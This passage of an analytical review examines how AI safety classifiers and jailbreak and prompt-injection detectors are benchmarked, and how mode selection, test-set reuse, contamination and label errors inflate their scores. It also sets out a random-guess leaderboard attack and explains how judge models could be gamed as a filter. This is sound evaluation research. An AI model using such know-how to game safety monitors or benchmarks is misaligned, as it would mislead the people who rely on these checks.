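| Counted as errors (published) | 49.9% | 65.7% | 55.5% |
| Counted as "safe" | 49.9% | 74.3% | 58.5% |
| Left out | 80.0% | 71.9% | 76.4% |
| Counted as "unsafe" | 87.5% | 65.7% | 79.8% |

The last method would move this model from seventh to fourth of ten if the other tools' scores stayed the same. None of the methods is wrong in itself. The last row shows the results for an operator who blocks any message without a clear verdict, and the second row shows them for one who lets such messages through.

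### Harm policies and metrics

A classifier trained on one definition of harm scores lower on a test set that uses another. *Poly-Guard* (2025), another version of Kang and colleagues' GuardSet-X paper, tests classifiers against the written rules of various platforms and industries. It is unrelated to the multilingual PolyGuard classifier. Under Instagram's rules, the classifiers' average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation, which many classifiers' own policies may not cover. A test with more hate speech examples and fewer identity misrepresentation examples could therefore produce a much higher average.

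Ding and colleagues' graded texts make it possible to change the definition of harm while keeping the same examples. When Qwen3Guard treats "controversial" as unsafe, its F1 on the 2,000 prompts is 82.6 under the strict definition and 54.8 under the loose one. Part of this drop occurs because half of the prompts are harmful under the strict definition but only a quarter are under the loose one. Even a program that flags everything would fall from 66.7 to 40.0. The definition also changes which treatment of "controversial" gives the higher F1. When Qwen3Guard treats it as safe, its F1 is 58.0 under the strict definition and 66.7 under the loose one.

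Testers also choose whether a response classifier is given the user's prompt along with the reply. Liu and colleagues gave three Llama Guard models a blank reply, which is harmless whatever the user asked. The models gave "safe" an average probability of about 63% after harmless prompts and between 16% and 29% after harmful ones. Their judgments depended partly on the prompt, so their test scores would probably change if they were given the reply alone.

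There is no common protocol for these choices. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, reports that organisations differ in what they assume about attackers, how many attempts they allow, which judges they use and how they report results. Each organisation's protocol may be reasonable, but the differences make scores from separate reports hard to compare.

The choice of metric can reverse a ranking even when the tools' verdicts stay the same. In Young's main test, a community version of Llama Guard passed 99.4% of harmless prompts, more than any other tool, but it caught only 4.5% of harmful ones and came last in overall accuracy. Qwen3Guard came first in overall accuracy but sixth on harmless prompts.

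Researchers can also misstate a tool's lead. Ding and colleagues say that FlexGuard beats GPT-5 by 9.64% on responses. Their table lists averages of 80.29 for FlexGuard and 77.43 for GPT-5, a difference of 2.9 points or 3.7%, so the published percentage is probably a mistake.

### Qwen3Guard's two modes

Qwen3Guard is the clearest example of one disclosed choice changing the headline result. Its "controversial" label counts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. When calculating the average, the Qwen Team used whichever mode had the higher F1 on each test set. The table gives the scores of the largest version, the 8B model, with the chosen mode in bold. PolyGuard is the rival with the highest average.

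| Prompt set | Strict | Loose | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | **82.8** | 71.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | **81.3** | 74.1 |
| Aegis | **91.4** | 76.0 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | **86.1** | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | **99.5** | 97.4 | 100 |
| HarmBench | **100** | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | **88.9** | 85.6 | 88.1 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 |

The scores in bold average 90.0, three points above PolyGuard, but either mode on its own averages less than PolyGuard. The smallest Qwen3Guard model's average depends even more on the choice of mode. With the better mode for each set, it averages 88.1, ahead of every rival. With a single mode throughout, it averages 84.7 (strict) or 84.6 (loose), below both PolyGuard and WildGuard.

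On English responses, the 8B model leads even without switching modes between test sets. It averages 83.9 with the better mode for each set, 83.6 in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode. The best rival, WildGuard, averages 79.9.

The Qwen Team prints the scores from both modes for every set, underlines the ones it selected and explains the average in the table captions. Readers can recalculate the averages because both scores are given. However, the team does not mention this selection in the caption of the report's opening chart, which also compares averages.

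In its defence, the team also argues that test sets follow different policies, so a classifier with a single cut-off will be too strict for some and too lenient for others. Strict mode suits Aegis, and loose mode suits the more permissive OpenAI Moderation. The results for prompts support this, because on each of the seven sets the same mode is better for all three sizes of Qwen3Guard. This agreement was inevitable on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, where every prompt is harmful and extra flags can only help, but on the other five sets it is evidence that the policies differ.

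The defence is weaker for responses. On XSTest, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardTest, the better mode depends on the size of the model, although the policy behind the labels does not change. For a multilingual set of responses, the team also used strict mode for Japanese and Korean and loose mode for the other languages it lists. Translations of one test set presumably share one policy, so choosing a mode by language mostly reflects noise. This choice adds only about 0.1 points to the average.

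#### Could a user choose the right mode in advance?

Someone who installs the classifier has no published F1 score for their own users' messages, but they may know how strict they want to be. Ding and colleagues' graded prompts suggest that this is often enough to choose between the modes, since strict mode did far better under their strict definition and loose mode did better under their loose one. On responses, knowing how strict to be would not have helped, because loose mode did better under all three definitions.

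An operator could also label a sample of real traffic and try both modes. The modes differ by 12 to 15 points on three of the Qwen Team's prompt sets (ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation and Aegis), and strict mode cannot score lower than the other mode on a fourth, HarmBench. A few hundred labelled prompts would usually be enough to detect a gap of 12 to 15 points if a fair share of them were harmful. The 90.0 is therefore probably a reasonable estimate of how Qwen3Guard performs when someone uses labelled data to pick the mode for each source of prompts.

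The comparison with PolyGuard is still uneven, because the competing models had only one setting each. Many of them can produce a probability, so the Qwen Team could have chosen a strict and a loose threshold for them as well. An experiment in the team's report indicates how much choosing a mode for each test set can raise the average. A version of its 4B model trained with only two labels, safe and unsafe, averages 85.8 on the seven prompt sets. An early version of the same model with the third label averages 85.6 in strict mode, 85.1 in loose mode and 89.4 with the better mode for each set. The third label did not improve the average in either fixed mode, so the whole gain of 3.6 points came from being able to switch modes between sets.

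The WildGuard paper lists the two Aegis-Guard models in separate rows. Picking the better model for each of the five test sets would have raised their shared average from 80.0 to 82.0.

Ding and colleagues also reported each Qwen3Guard mode separately when they retested the 8B model on five public prompt sets. Strict mode averaged 79.7 and loose mode 84.0, both below the 84.4 of a rival tool, BingoGuard. With the better mode for each set, Qwen3Guard would have averaged 85.7 and come first. In both reports, Qwen3Guard ranks first on prompts only when it can switch modes and the other tools cannot. Reporting each mode separately is a small step towards a specification curve, which shows a result under every reasonable combination of choices.

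### Eight first places out of fourteen

The Qwen Team says that Qwen3Guard has the top score on 8 of 14 public English benchmarks. The count is correct, but Qwen3Guard had more chances than any rival. With three sizes and two modes, it had six entries against seven baselines. If all thirteen entries were equally likely to come first on each benchmark, Qwen3Guard would get 14 × 6/13, or about 6.5, first places on average. If the benchmarks were also independent, it would get eight or more about 29% of the time.

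This calculation only illustrates how extra entries help. The thirteen entries are not equally likely to come first, since some rivals score far below others on nearly every set. The six Qwen3Guard entries are also versions of one system, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If they were identical, they would count as one entry out of eight and could expect 1.75 first places.

A better check is to keep one entry across all the test sets. The 8B model in strict mode beats all seven rivals on seven sets and ties with WildGuard on an eighth. Only the first place on ToxicChat depends on switching to loose mode. The count of wins is therefore much more robust than the average for prompts, although one of the seven sets is the team's own, "Think". Some of the wins are also very small. On HarmBench's prompts, the lead over Llama Guard 3 is 1.0 point, or about five prompts, which is too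 few to be statistically significant.

### Evidence that selection happens

The Qwen Team's average uses a setting chosen by its test score, which the team disclosed. The other examples mostly show that teams had the opportunity to make such choices. A different template would have raised ShieldGemma's accuracy, and a different set of benchmarks would have favoured NemoGuard, but neither fact shows how any team made its decisions.

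Direct evidence of undisclosed selection comes from chat models. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million of these contests and 243 models. They found that the organisers let a few companies test many variants in private and withhold scores. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

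If 27 variants were equally good, the best score among them would be about two standard errors too high on average. Real variants differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead would be genuine. The study shows that companies tested variants privately and did not have to publish every score, but it cannot show how each company decided what to release. Several of its authors work for Cohere, which has models on the same leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.

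The most detailed evidence of reporting bias in machine learning comes from physics. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve fluid equations faster than standard methods. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. Many compared a fast, rough machine learning solution with a slow, highly accurate standard one, although the standard method could also have run faster at lower accuracy. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method won seven.

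They then looked for missing negative results. In a random sample of papers, 232 abstracts mentioned experimental results that were good or bad for machine learning. Of these, 220 (95%) mentioned only good results and none mentioned only bad ones. Because this could also happen if the methods nearly always worked, they checked 60 papers on a technique that specialists know to be slower than standard methods. Only 7 of the 60 reported its speed relative to those methods anywhere in the text. By comparison, 61 of the 76 papers that claimed an advantage reported it in the abstract.

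McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence rather than proof, since other factors may have contributed. They judged the baselines themselves, and their review covers one specialised field. They also stress that researchers have good intentions, but look for ways machine learning is useful and spend less time writing up the ways it is not.

Scientific studies that use machine learning tend to report higher accuracy when they have less data, although more data should not make a properly trained model worse. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) attributes this pattern to overfitting (learning quirks of a particular sample) and publication bias. Scores vary more in small samples, and researchers are more likely to publish the high ones.

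Nobody appears to have made a comparable count for safety classifiers. The papers that introduce them nearly always report better results than at least some competing classifiers. Selective reporting would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if every paper were complete and accurate, because a team whose new classifier performs worse than existing ones has little reason to release it or write a paper about it. Researchers would need records of unpublished classifiers and test runs to tell the two explanations apart.

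## What happens when everyone tests on the same data?

Most developers of safety classifiers test on the same few public datasets, and a team may use each one many times before a release. If a version scores badly on ToxicChat, the team can change the training data or the threshold and test again. Other teams then build on whatever worked. Through this process, called adaptive reuse, earlier scores influence later design choices even if no test example enters the training data.

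### Why the interval needs a fixed classifier

An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the test examples are random draws and that the classifier was finished before its developers saw any results. Suppose a classifier misses 10 of 100 harmful prompts, and the team adjusts it until it misses two. Its recall on those prompts is now 98%, but on another 100 prompts from the same source it might be 92%. The team kept this version because it did well on the first 100 prompts, so they are no longer a random sample for testing it. For this reason, the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping test data in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

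Testing many classifiers does little harm if the team fixes all of them in advance. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard result, Hoeffding's bound. If a team tests k fixed classifiers on n examples, the probability that at least one measured error rate is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n)

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln(40k) / (2n)). On the 1,725 prompts of WildGuardTest, ε is 3.3 points for one classifier, 4.9 for 100 and 5.5 for 1,000. The error is of order √(log k / n), so it grows slowly with the number of classifiers.

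The calculation changes if each classifier can depend on earlier scores. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains why. A score on n examples can take n + 1 values, and a developer might respond to each value with a different next classifier. In round k, the developer could be testing any of up to (n + 1)ᵏ⁻¹ classifiers, and the bound has to cover all of them. The logarithm of that number is roughly proportional to k, so the possible error is of order √(k / n), apart from a minor factor. For 100 tests on 1,725 prompts, √(log k / n) is about 5 points and √(k / n) is about 24.

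### Climbing a leaderboard with random guesses

Blum and Hardt show that an error of order √(k / n) can really occur. Their attack works on any test with two labels and a leaderboard that reports exact scores:

1. Submit k lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that score 50% or better.
3. For each example, take the majority vote of the lists that remain.

On 4,000 labels, a list that passes the second step is right about 2,025 times on average, 25 more than expected by chance. One such list is nearly worthless, but the lists are independent guesses, so their errors partly cancel in the vote while their small advantages add up. The table gives approximate accuracies, calculated from the normal distribution, for leaderboards with 4,000 labels and with 359, the size of the Aegis prompt set.

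| Random lists submitted | Best single list, 4,000 labels | Majority vote, 4,000 labels | Best single list, 359 labels | Majority vote, 359 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52% | 54% | 57% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 61% | 59% | 83% |

On new examples, every entry in the table would be 50%. Blum and Hardt confirmed this in a simulation with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the leaderboard score. The combined list's leaderboard score improved, but its accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance. The attack doesn't require reading any of the examples.

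Even an honest team that keeps each change that raises its test score, and drops the others, accumulates small gains that may be specific to the test set. How much this inflates scores in practice has to be measured.

### Little damage on ImageNet and Kaggle

The best-known evidence comes from image recognition. By 2019, researchers had been tuning models on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They did the same with 2,000 images for a smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test set than on the original, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set.

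Recht and colleagues divide a fall in accuracy on a new test into three parts. The *adaptivity gap* is how much reuse inflated the old score, the *distribution gap* is the difference in difficulty between the old and new sources, and the remainder is sampling error in the new test. With 10,000 images, sampling error is at most about one point. Comparing many models helps separate the other two parts, which a single model's scores cannot do. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test, so if reuse were the cause, their gains should shrink on the new images. Instead, each extra point on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. They could recover nearly the original accuracies by including only the easiest images from their pool.

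Very small leads were less stable. The model in first place on the old ImageNet test came third on the new one, and the model in fourth place came first, although both scored 72.2% on the new test.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) studied 120 contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. Kaggle randomly splits each test set into a public part, on which contestants see their scores throughout the contest, and a private part, which determines the winner. Both parts usually come from the same source, so a difference in difficulty can't explain a gap between the two scores.

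In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, most average gaps lay between −2 and +2 points and were as often negative as positive. Contests had up to 35,000 submissions. Among the top 10% of submissions in the four largest contests, the clearest sign of overfitting was a gap of about one point. Statistical tests found more gaps than chance would produce, especially among the best submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred, but it was small.

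Five contests had larger gaps. One had a public test set of 90 examples, two had private sets of 100 and 209, and one had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. In the fifth, the split between public and private data was not random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

#### Why the worst case did not occur

Mania and colleagues offer one explanation, which is that most models make similar mistakes. They compared 66 ImageNet models and counted how often two models were both right or both wrong on the same image. This happened on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if the models made mistakes independently. Testing a near copy of an earlier model adds little chance of a lucky score, so testing 1,000 similar models causes less overfitting than testing 1,000 unrelated ones.

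This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Mania and colleagues expect that other factors also contribute, including the number of classes and how researchers use scores. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best learn much less about the test set than an attacker who uses every score.

ImageNet also has a large test set. Its 50,000 validation images are enough to measure the accuracy of about 257,000 fixed models with 95% confidence that every measurement is within one percentage point of the true value, even without allowing for similarity between the models. On 1,725 prompts, the measured accuracy of a single classifier whose true accuracy is 85% would be off by more than a point about a quarter of the time.

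### Are small safety sets protected too?

The reassuring results may not carry over to safety classifiers. None of the common public safety sets, as researchers usually score them, reaches the 10,000 examples that Roelofs and colleagues recommend, and SimpleSafetyTests has only 100. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), which estimates how much a model could have overfitted its test data, also treats the error for models fixed in advance as a minor concern because machine learning test sets typically have at least 10,000 examples.

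Safety test sets usually have only two labels, harmful and harmless. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical results showing that it is harder to overfit a test set through reuse when the task has many classes, as ImageNet does. With two labels, a random guess is right half the time, which makes it easier to combine guesses into predictions that overfit the test set.

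Anyone can download the labels of ToxicChat or WildGuardTest, read a classifier's mistakes one by one and write training examples to fix them. Reading the mistakes reveals much more than a single score, and Kaggle contestants can't do it because they can't see the test labels. ImageNet is a closer parallel in this respect, because most papers developed and tested their models on the same validation images.

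Wrong labels add another risk. If 5% of a test set's labels are wrong, a team can gain up to five points by making its classifier agree with them, even though this makes the classifier worse. A rebuilt test set would expose this only if the errors were one-off. If annotators followed the same flawed guidelines again, they would repeat the same kinds of errors, and the classifier would keep its inflated score.

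Safety classifiers may also have some of ImageNet's protection against overfitting to a shared test set. Many of them start from the same few families of language models and use overlapping training data, so they probably make similar mistakes. But nobody appears to have measured how similar their mistakes are to check for this protection, or rebuilt a safety test set the way Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's.

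#### Evidence since 2019

Later studies of other tasks have mixed results. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* examined automated searches for the best training settings and found that selecting by validation score did no harm in about 60% of runs. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) openly describes adaptive reuse. Its researchers repeatedly retrained a language model to refine their training data, judging progress on one group of benchmarks. The final data improved scores on both those benchmarks and a held-out group, but the held-out group improved less. The held-out benchmarks were also harder, which may explain part of the difference.

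Newer language models give more cause for concern. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) retested two of them on 89 programming tasks and on modified versions of those tasks. On the modified versions, the success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. This suggests that developers optimised the models for familiar tasks, although the modifications may also have made the tasks harder.

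The best-documented case among safety classifiers is a small one. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) built a detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that try to override a model's original ones). They scored at least eight versions on the same 50 synthetic prompts and used the results to decide what to build next. On these prompts, the final version has an F1 of 0.92 and the best earlier one has 0.87, a difference of about two errors. The final version's F1 also depends heavily on the threshold, rising from 0.77 at the usual 0.5 to 0.92 at 0.65.

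Neves and colleagues then tested their classifier on JBB-Behaviors, a public set of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, where its F1 was 0.714. Even this score is inflated, because it uses the threshold that worked best on JBB-Behaviors itself, 0.80. A program that flagged all 200 prompts would get 0.667. Some of the drop from 0.92 must come from the different kind of prompt, so the drop does not measure overfitting alone. Neves and colleagues disclose how they used the 50 prompts, call the test on them a feasibility probe, and warn readers against tuning thresholds on test data.

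### Reuse, contamination and shared sources

Adaptive reuse is easy to confuse with two other problems that also make a classifier's score on a familiar test set a poor predictor of its performance on new prompts.

| Practice | What developers use from the test's source | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive reuse | Scores, or lists of mistakes | Rebuild the test set by the same procedure |
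| Contamination | The test examples themselves, or near copies, as training data | Search the training data, or see whether a model can recite the test |
| Training on a sister split | Other examples from the same dataset as training data | Test on datasets that played no part in training |

#### Contamination

Contamination usually leaves only indirect evidence, such as a suspiciously high score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports more direct evidence for four public base models, which are language models not yet trained for a particular use. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. They counted another test example as leaked only if the model wrote out that example's complete question, any options and the reference answer, none of which was in the input.

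ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from memory, including a typo in the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. When the researchers marked every leaked example as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. This drop is larger than the amount the leak added to its score, because the model would have solved some of those problems anyway.

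This matters for safety classifiers because many are fine-tuned language models, and a developer who excludes test data from fine-tuning may still start from a contaminated base model. However, none of the 20 benchmarks was a safety set, so the study can't show whether any model has memorised ToxicChat or WildGuardTest. The method would also be hard to use on a finished classifier that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", so an auditor would have to examine its base model or training data.

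Language models can score well on a test by memorising it. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers deliberately overfitted small language models to public test sets, and the models reached strong leaderboard scores without any broader ability.

#### Training on the sister split

Many datasets are split into training and test parts. Training a classifier on the training part is legitimate and common, and the test score then correctly estimates its performance on new examples from the same source. But a comparison with other classifiers is uneven if they were not trained on data from that source.

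Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues (2024) give a clearly documented example in *Attack Atlas*. They fine-tuned a small BERT language model on 60% of a collection of datasets and tested it on another 20%, alongside tools they had not trained on the same data. Across ten sets of attacks from these sources, BERT's average recall was 90%, against 67% for Llama Guard 2. BERT also led on the two sets they marked as ones it had not trained on, with recall of 71% against 15% on ToxicChat and 94% against 89% on the other.

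BERT's advantage in recall therefore doesn't depend only on shared sources. But all the harmless datasets in the comparison came from sources BERT had trained on, so its false positive rate on unfamiliar prompts is unknown. Even on XSTest, one of those sources, it flagged 29% of the safe prompts, while Llama Guard 2 flagged none.

WildGuard has a similar advantage on WildGuardTest, because its training data and the test set both come from the WildGuardMix collection. Its lead over the best open rival is 10.4 points on WildGuardTest's prompts, compared with 6.1 on the average of the five public prompt sets. The shared source may explain part of the difference, although the kinds of prompts differ too.

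*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the effect more systematically, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. It compared ordinary splits, in which every dataset contributes both training and test examples, with tests on a dataset left out of training entirely. According to Neves and colleagues, it found that ordinary splits can inflate a detector's AUC (how well it ranks attacks above harmless prompts) by up to 8.4 points.

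One reason may be the makeup of the collection. After Fomin merged two of the datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones. A detector can label prompts from those eleven correctly without learning anything about attacks, by using features such as length or formatting to recognise which dataset a prompt comes from. This doesn't help with prompts from a dataset it wasn't trained on.

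### From a perfect score to zero

Neves and colleagues also tested a rival detector, protectai-v2, on their two sets. Its F1 was 1.000 on the 50 synthetic prompts and 0.000 on the 200 prompts of JBB-Behaviors. They see this as evidence of memorisation and a complete failure to generalise to attacks published after the detector's release.

The fall is real, but memorisation is only one possible cause. A language model wrote the 50 prompts, and Neves and colleagues warn that it may have reproduced publicly known attack patterns. That makes overlap with the detector's training data plausible, but they don't report finding any of the prompts there. A detector could also get a perfect score on 50 typical attacks by learning what such attacks look like, without memorising any of them.

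The two sets also test different abilities. Fomin describes protectai's detector as a dedicated tool for prompt injection, whereas JBB-Behaviors consists of requests for harmful content and harmless counterparts. A detector designed to catch attempts to override instructions may not flag a plainly worded harmful request. On JBB-Behaviors, protectai-v2 flagged none of the harmful prompts and 1% of the harmless ones.

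The zero also depends on the threshold. The detector's AUC was 0.600, so it ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 60% of the time, which is poor but better than chance. Neves and colleagues list 0.000 as its best F1 over a range of thresholds, but this can't be the best over all thresholds, because one low enough to flag everything would give 0.667. The test shows that an operator can't rely on protectai-v2 to catch plain harmful requests, but not how much of the perfect score came from memorization.

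### Public and new prompts in Young's test

Young's *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* contains the largest reported drop in accuracy from public to new prompts for a well-known safety classifier. Young tested Qwen3Guard-8B on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. It labelled 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that the model may have overfitted to public benchmarks or been trained on their contents.

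The two groups also differ in their share of harmful prompts, which is about 93% for the new prompts (135 of 145) and 62% for the public ones (800 of 1,300). A classifier that rarely flags anything gets most harmless prompts right, and the new set has proportionally fewer of them. Its accuracy is therefore lower on the new prompts even if it misses the same share of harmful prompts in both groups.

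If we assume that each classifier correctly passed the ten harmless new prompts, we can use the published accuracies to compare how many of the new and public harmful prompts it caught. Qwen3Guard labelled 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly, so it caught 39 of the 135 harmful ones, or 29%. It caught 767 harmful prompts in the whole test, so it caught 728 of the 800 public ones, or 91%. The table shows the same calculation for the nine classifiers in Young's comparison.

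| Classifier | Reported accuracy, public → new | Reported gap | Harmful prompts caught, public → new | Gap on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 57.2 points | 91% → 29% | 62 points |
| WildGuard | 87.1% → 41.5% | 45.6 | 85% → 37% | 48 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% → 24.1% | 40.6 | 49% → 19% | 31 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% → 27.6% | 38.6 | 49% → 22% | 27 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | 37.9 | 83% → 43% | 40 |
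| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% → 29.7% | 27.8 | 34% → 24% | 9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 26.2 | 22% → 19% | 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% → 51.0% | 9.9 | 59% → 47% | 12 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 6.5 | 51% → 46% | 5 |

Qwen3Guard's fall gets slightly larger, and it would still be about 53 points even if the classifier had flagged all ten harmless new prompts. But the reported gap for Llama Guard 3 8B nearly disappears. The remaining three points are well within the sampling error of about seven points either way. Llama Guard 3 8B caught few harmful prompts of either kind, so its detection rate had little room to fall.

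Young recommends judging classifiers mainly by how well they generalise, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B has the smallest gap. But a small gap doesn't show that a classifier is accurate, since one that flagged prompts at random would have no gap. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B and Llama Guard 3 1B caught the largest shares of new harmful prompts, but both passed fewer than two-thirds of the harmless prompts in the whole test.

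#### What else could explain the fall?

Sampling error is too small to explain Qwen3Guard's result. With 135 harmful prompts, its recall on the new set is uncertain by about eight points either way, or somewhat more because prompts in the same category resemble each other. Two possible explanations remain under the ImageNet study's framework, either reuse or contamination, or a change in the prompts.

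The new prompts were written for the study and were meant to be hard. Young acknowledges that writing them in-house may have favoured styles of attack he expected to succeed. Recht and colleagues found a fall of more than ten points on ImageNet even though they tried to copy the original procedure. A much larger fall is unsurprising when the new examples are deliberately different.

Some of the labels are also debatable. The prompts that the study says a classifier should refuse include messages about mental health crises and borderline cases. Its published examples include a question about household safety and a customer's plea for an exception to a returns policy. A classifier trained to find dangerous content could reasonably pass these. The study reports a kappa of 0.89 between its annotators, which shows that they applied its definition consistently but not that the classifiers' developers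 shared it.

Qwen3Guard may be at a particular disadvantage here. In describing how he read the verdicts, Young mentions the labels "safe" and "unsafe" but not Qwen3Guard's third label, "controversial". If the classifier often labeled borderline prompts "controversial" and the test counted them as safe, Qwen3Guard would score lower on the new set than it would in strict mode.

The change in ranking is some evidence that general difficulty isn't the only factor. On ImageNet, harder images lowered every model's score but hardly changed the ranking. Here, Qwen3Guard leads WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3 on harmful public prompts but trails both on the new ones. This could be because its development made heavier use of public data, or because its policy defines harm more narrowly.

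Contamination is possible because public collections of attacks end up in training data. For example, Neves and colleagues trained one version of GuardNet on real-world jailbreaks from TrustAIRLab, a collection that Young used for testing. Young accepts that his results cannot prove contamination.

The paper's dataset table also contains an error. Its rows add up to 1,545 prompts, not the stated 1,445. The harmful prompts add up correctly to 935, but the harmless ones add up to 610, not the stated 510. A later table of prompts by category also has 510 harmless ones, and the published accuracies fit the smaller total, so the study probably used 100 fewer harmless prompts than the rows list. The recalculation for harmful prompts is probably unaffected.

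A better test for overfitting would use new prompts, collected and labelled by the same procedure as one of the public sets. If Qwen3Guard's score dropped much more between the original set and the new one than the scores of classifiers released before the original set, reuse or contamination would be a more likely cause than harder prompts.

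## Can test data be kept secret, and does that help?

In a held-out evaluation, somebody else keeps the test data, so developers can't inflate a classifier's score by training on the data or reading through the classifier's mistakes. Secrecy doesn't correct wrong labels, and developers can still learn about the hidden examples from the scores they get back.

### Who keeps the data

The holder of secret test data can be a government or an industry body, such as MLCommons, a non-profit that runs the AILuminate safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute has a private set of prompts meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. The UK's AI Security Institute first tries to bring out a model's full abilities, then measures them on separate tasks, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST launched a series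 of voluntary tests on data that developers can't see, starting with image analysis.

Contests such as Kaggle's pick the winner using a part of the hidden data on which competitors get no feedback beforehand. This let researchers detect the few cases of serious overfitting in these contests.

Whoever holds the test data can also replace examples regularly, so that a leak does less damage. But the new examples may be harder or easier than the old ones, as happened when researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set, so the holder has to run some systems on both versions before comparing scores between the two.

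### AILuminate

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of a benchmark that grades chat systems, not classifiers. MLCommons tests each system with prompts that invite harmful replies in 12 categories, such as violent crime and self-harm, and counts the replies that break its rules.

Three suppliers wrote the prompts. MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 at random from the same pool, each with 1,000 prompts per category. Developers can practise on one set, and the other stays confidential and determines the grade. According to the paper, a tenth of the practice set is public and the rest is available on request, but MLCommons's website lists all 12,000 practice prompts as public.

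The random split makes overfitting easy to measure, because a difference in difficulty can't explain a large gap between the two scores. If a system breaks the rules on 2% of prompts in both sets, the measured rates would usually differ by no more than about 0.35 percentage points by chance (somewhat more if many prompts are variants of one another). The paper omits all results because MLCommons may correct them online, so it doesn't show whether large gaps occur.

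#### Classifiers as judges

Several models together classify each reply as breaking the rules or not. Some are general language models with special instructions, and others are safety classifiers that MLCommons trained further. MLCommons considered Llama Guard, WildGuard, Aegis-Guard and ShieldGemma for this role. Two companies supplied human labels for the training data, using the majority vote of three raters for each reply. People also check a small share of the models' classifications.

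MLCommons keeps the final choice of judges secret. A developer who knew which judges were chosen could run them as a filter on its own chat system and get a perfect score without making the system perfectly safe.

#### Grades and their uncertainty

The grade depends on how a system's rate of violating replies compares with that of a reference system. The reference is the worse of the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

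| Grade | Share of violating replies |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | 3 times the reference rate or more |

Ghosh and colleagues report uncertainty as an error band, calculated from how often the judges miss violations and how often they flag acceptable replies. They warn that a band can span several grades. The band leaves out two other sources of error, the choice of prompts and the randomness of a system's replies, which they expect to be smaller.

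The choice of prompts matters for the top grade. A system with 12 violating replies out of 12,000 would just reach Excellent, but the confidence interval for its violation rate runs from about 0.06% to 0.17%. In a single category, even a system with no violating replies in 1,000 could have a true violation rate of 0.3%.

The judges are a bigger obstacle. MLCommons tuned them to miss as few violations as possible, so they often flag acceptable replies. If they wrongly flag more than one reply in 1,000, even a flawless chat system can't expect to earn a rating of Excellent. In the main text, Ghosh and colleagues call the false-alarm rate high, but a questionnaire in their appendix lists it as reliably low.

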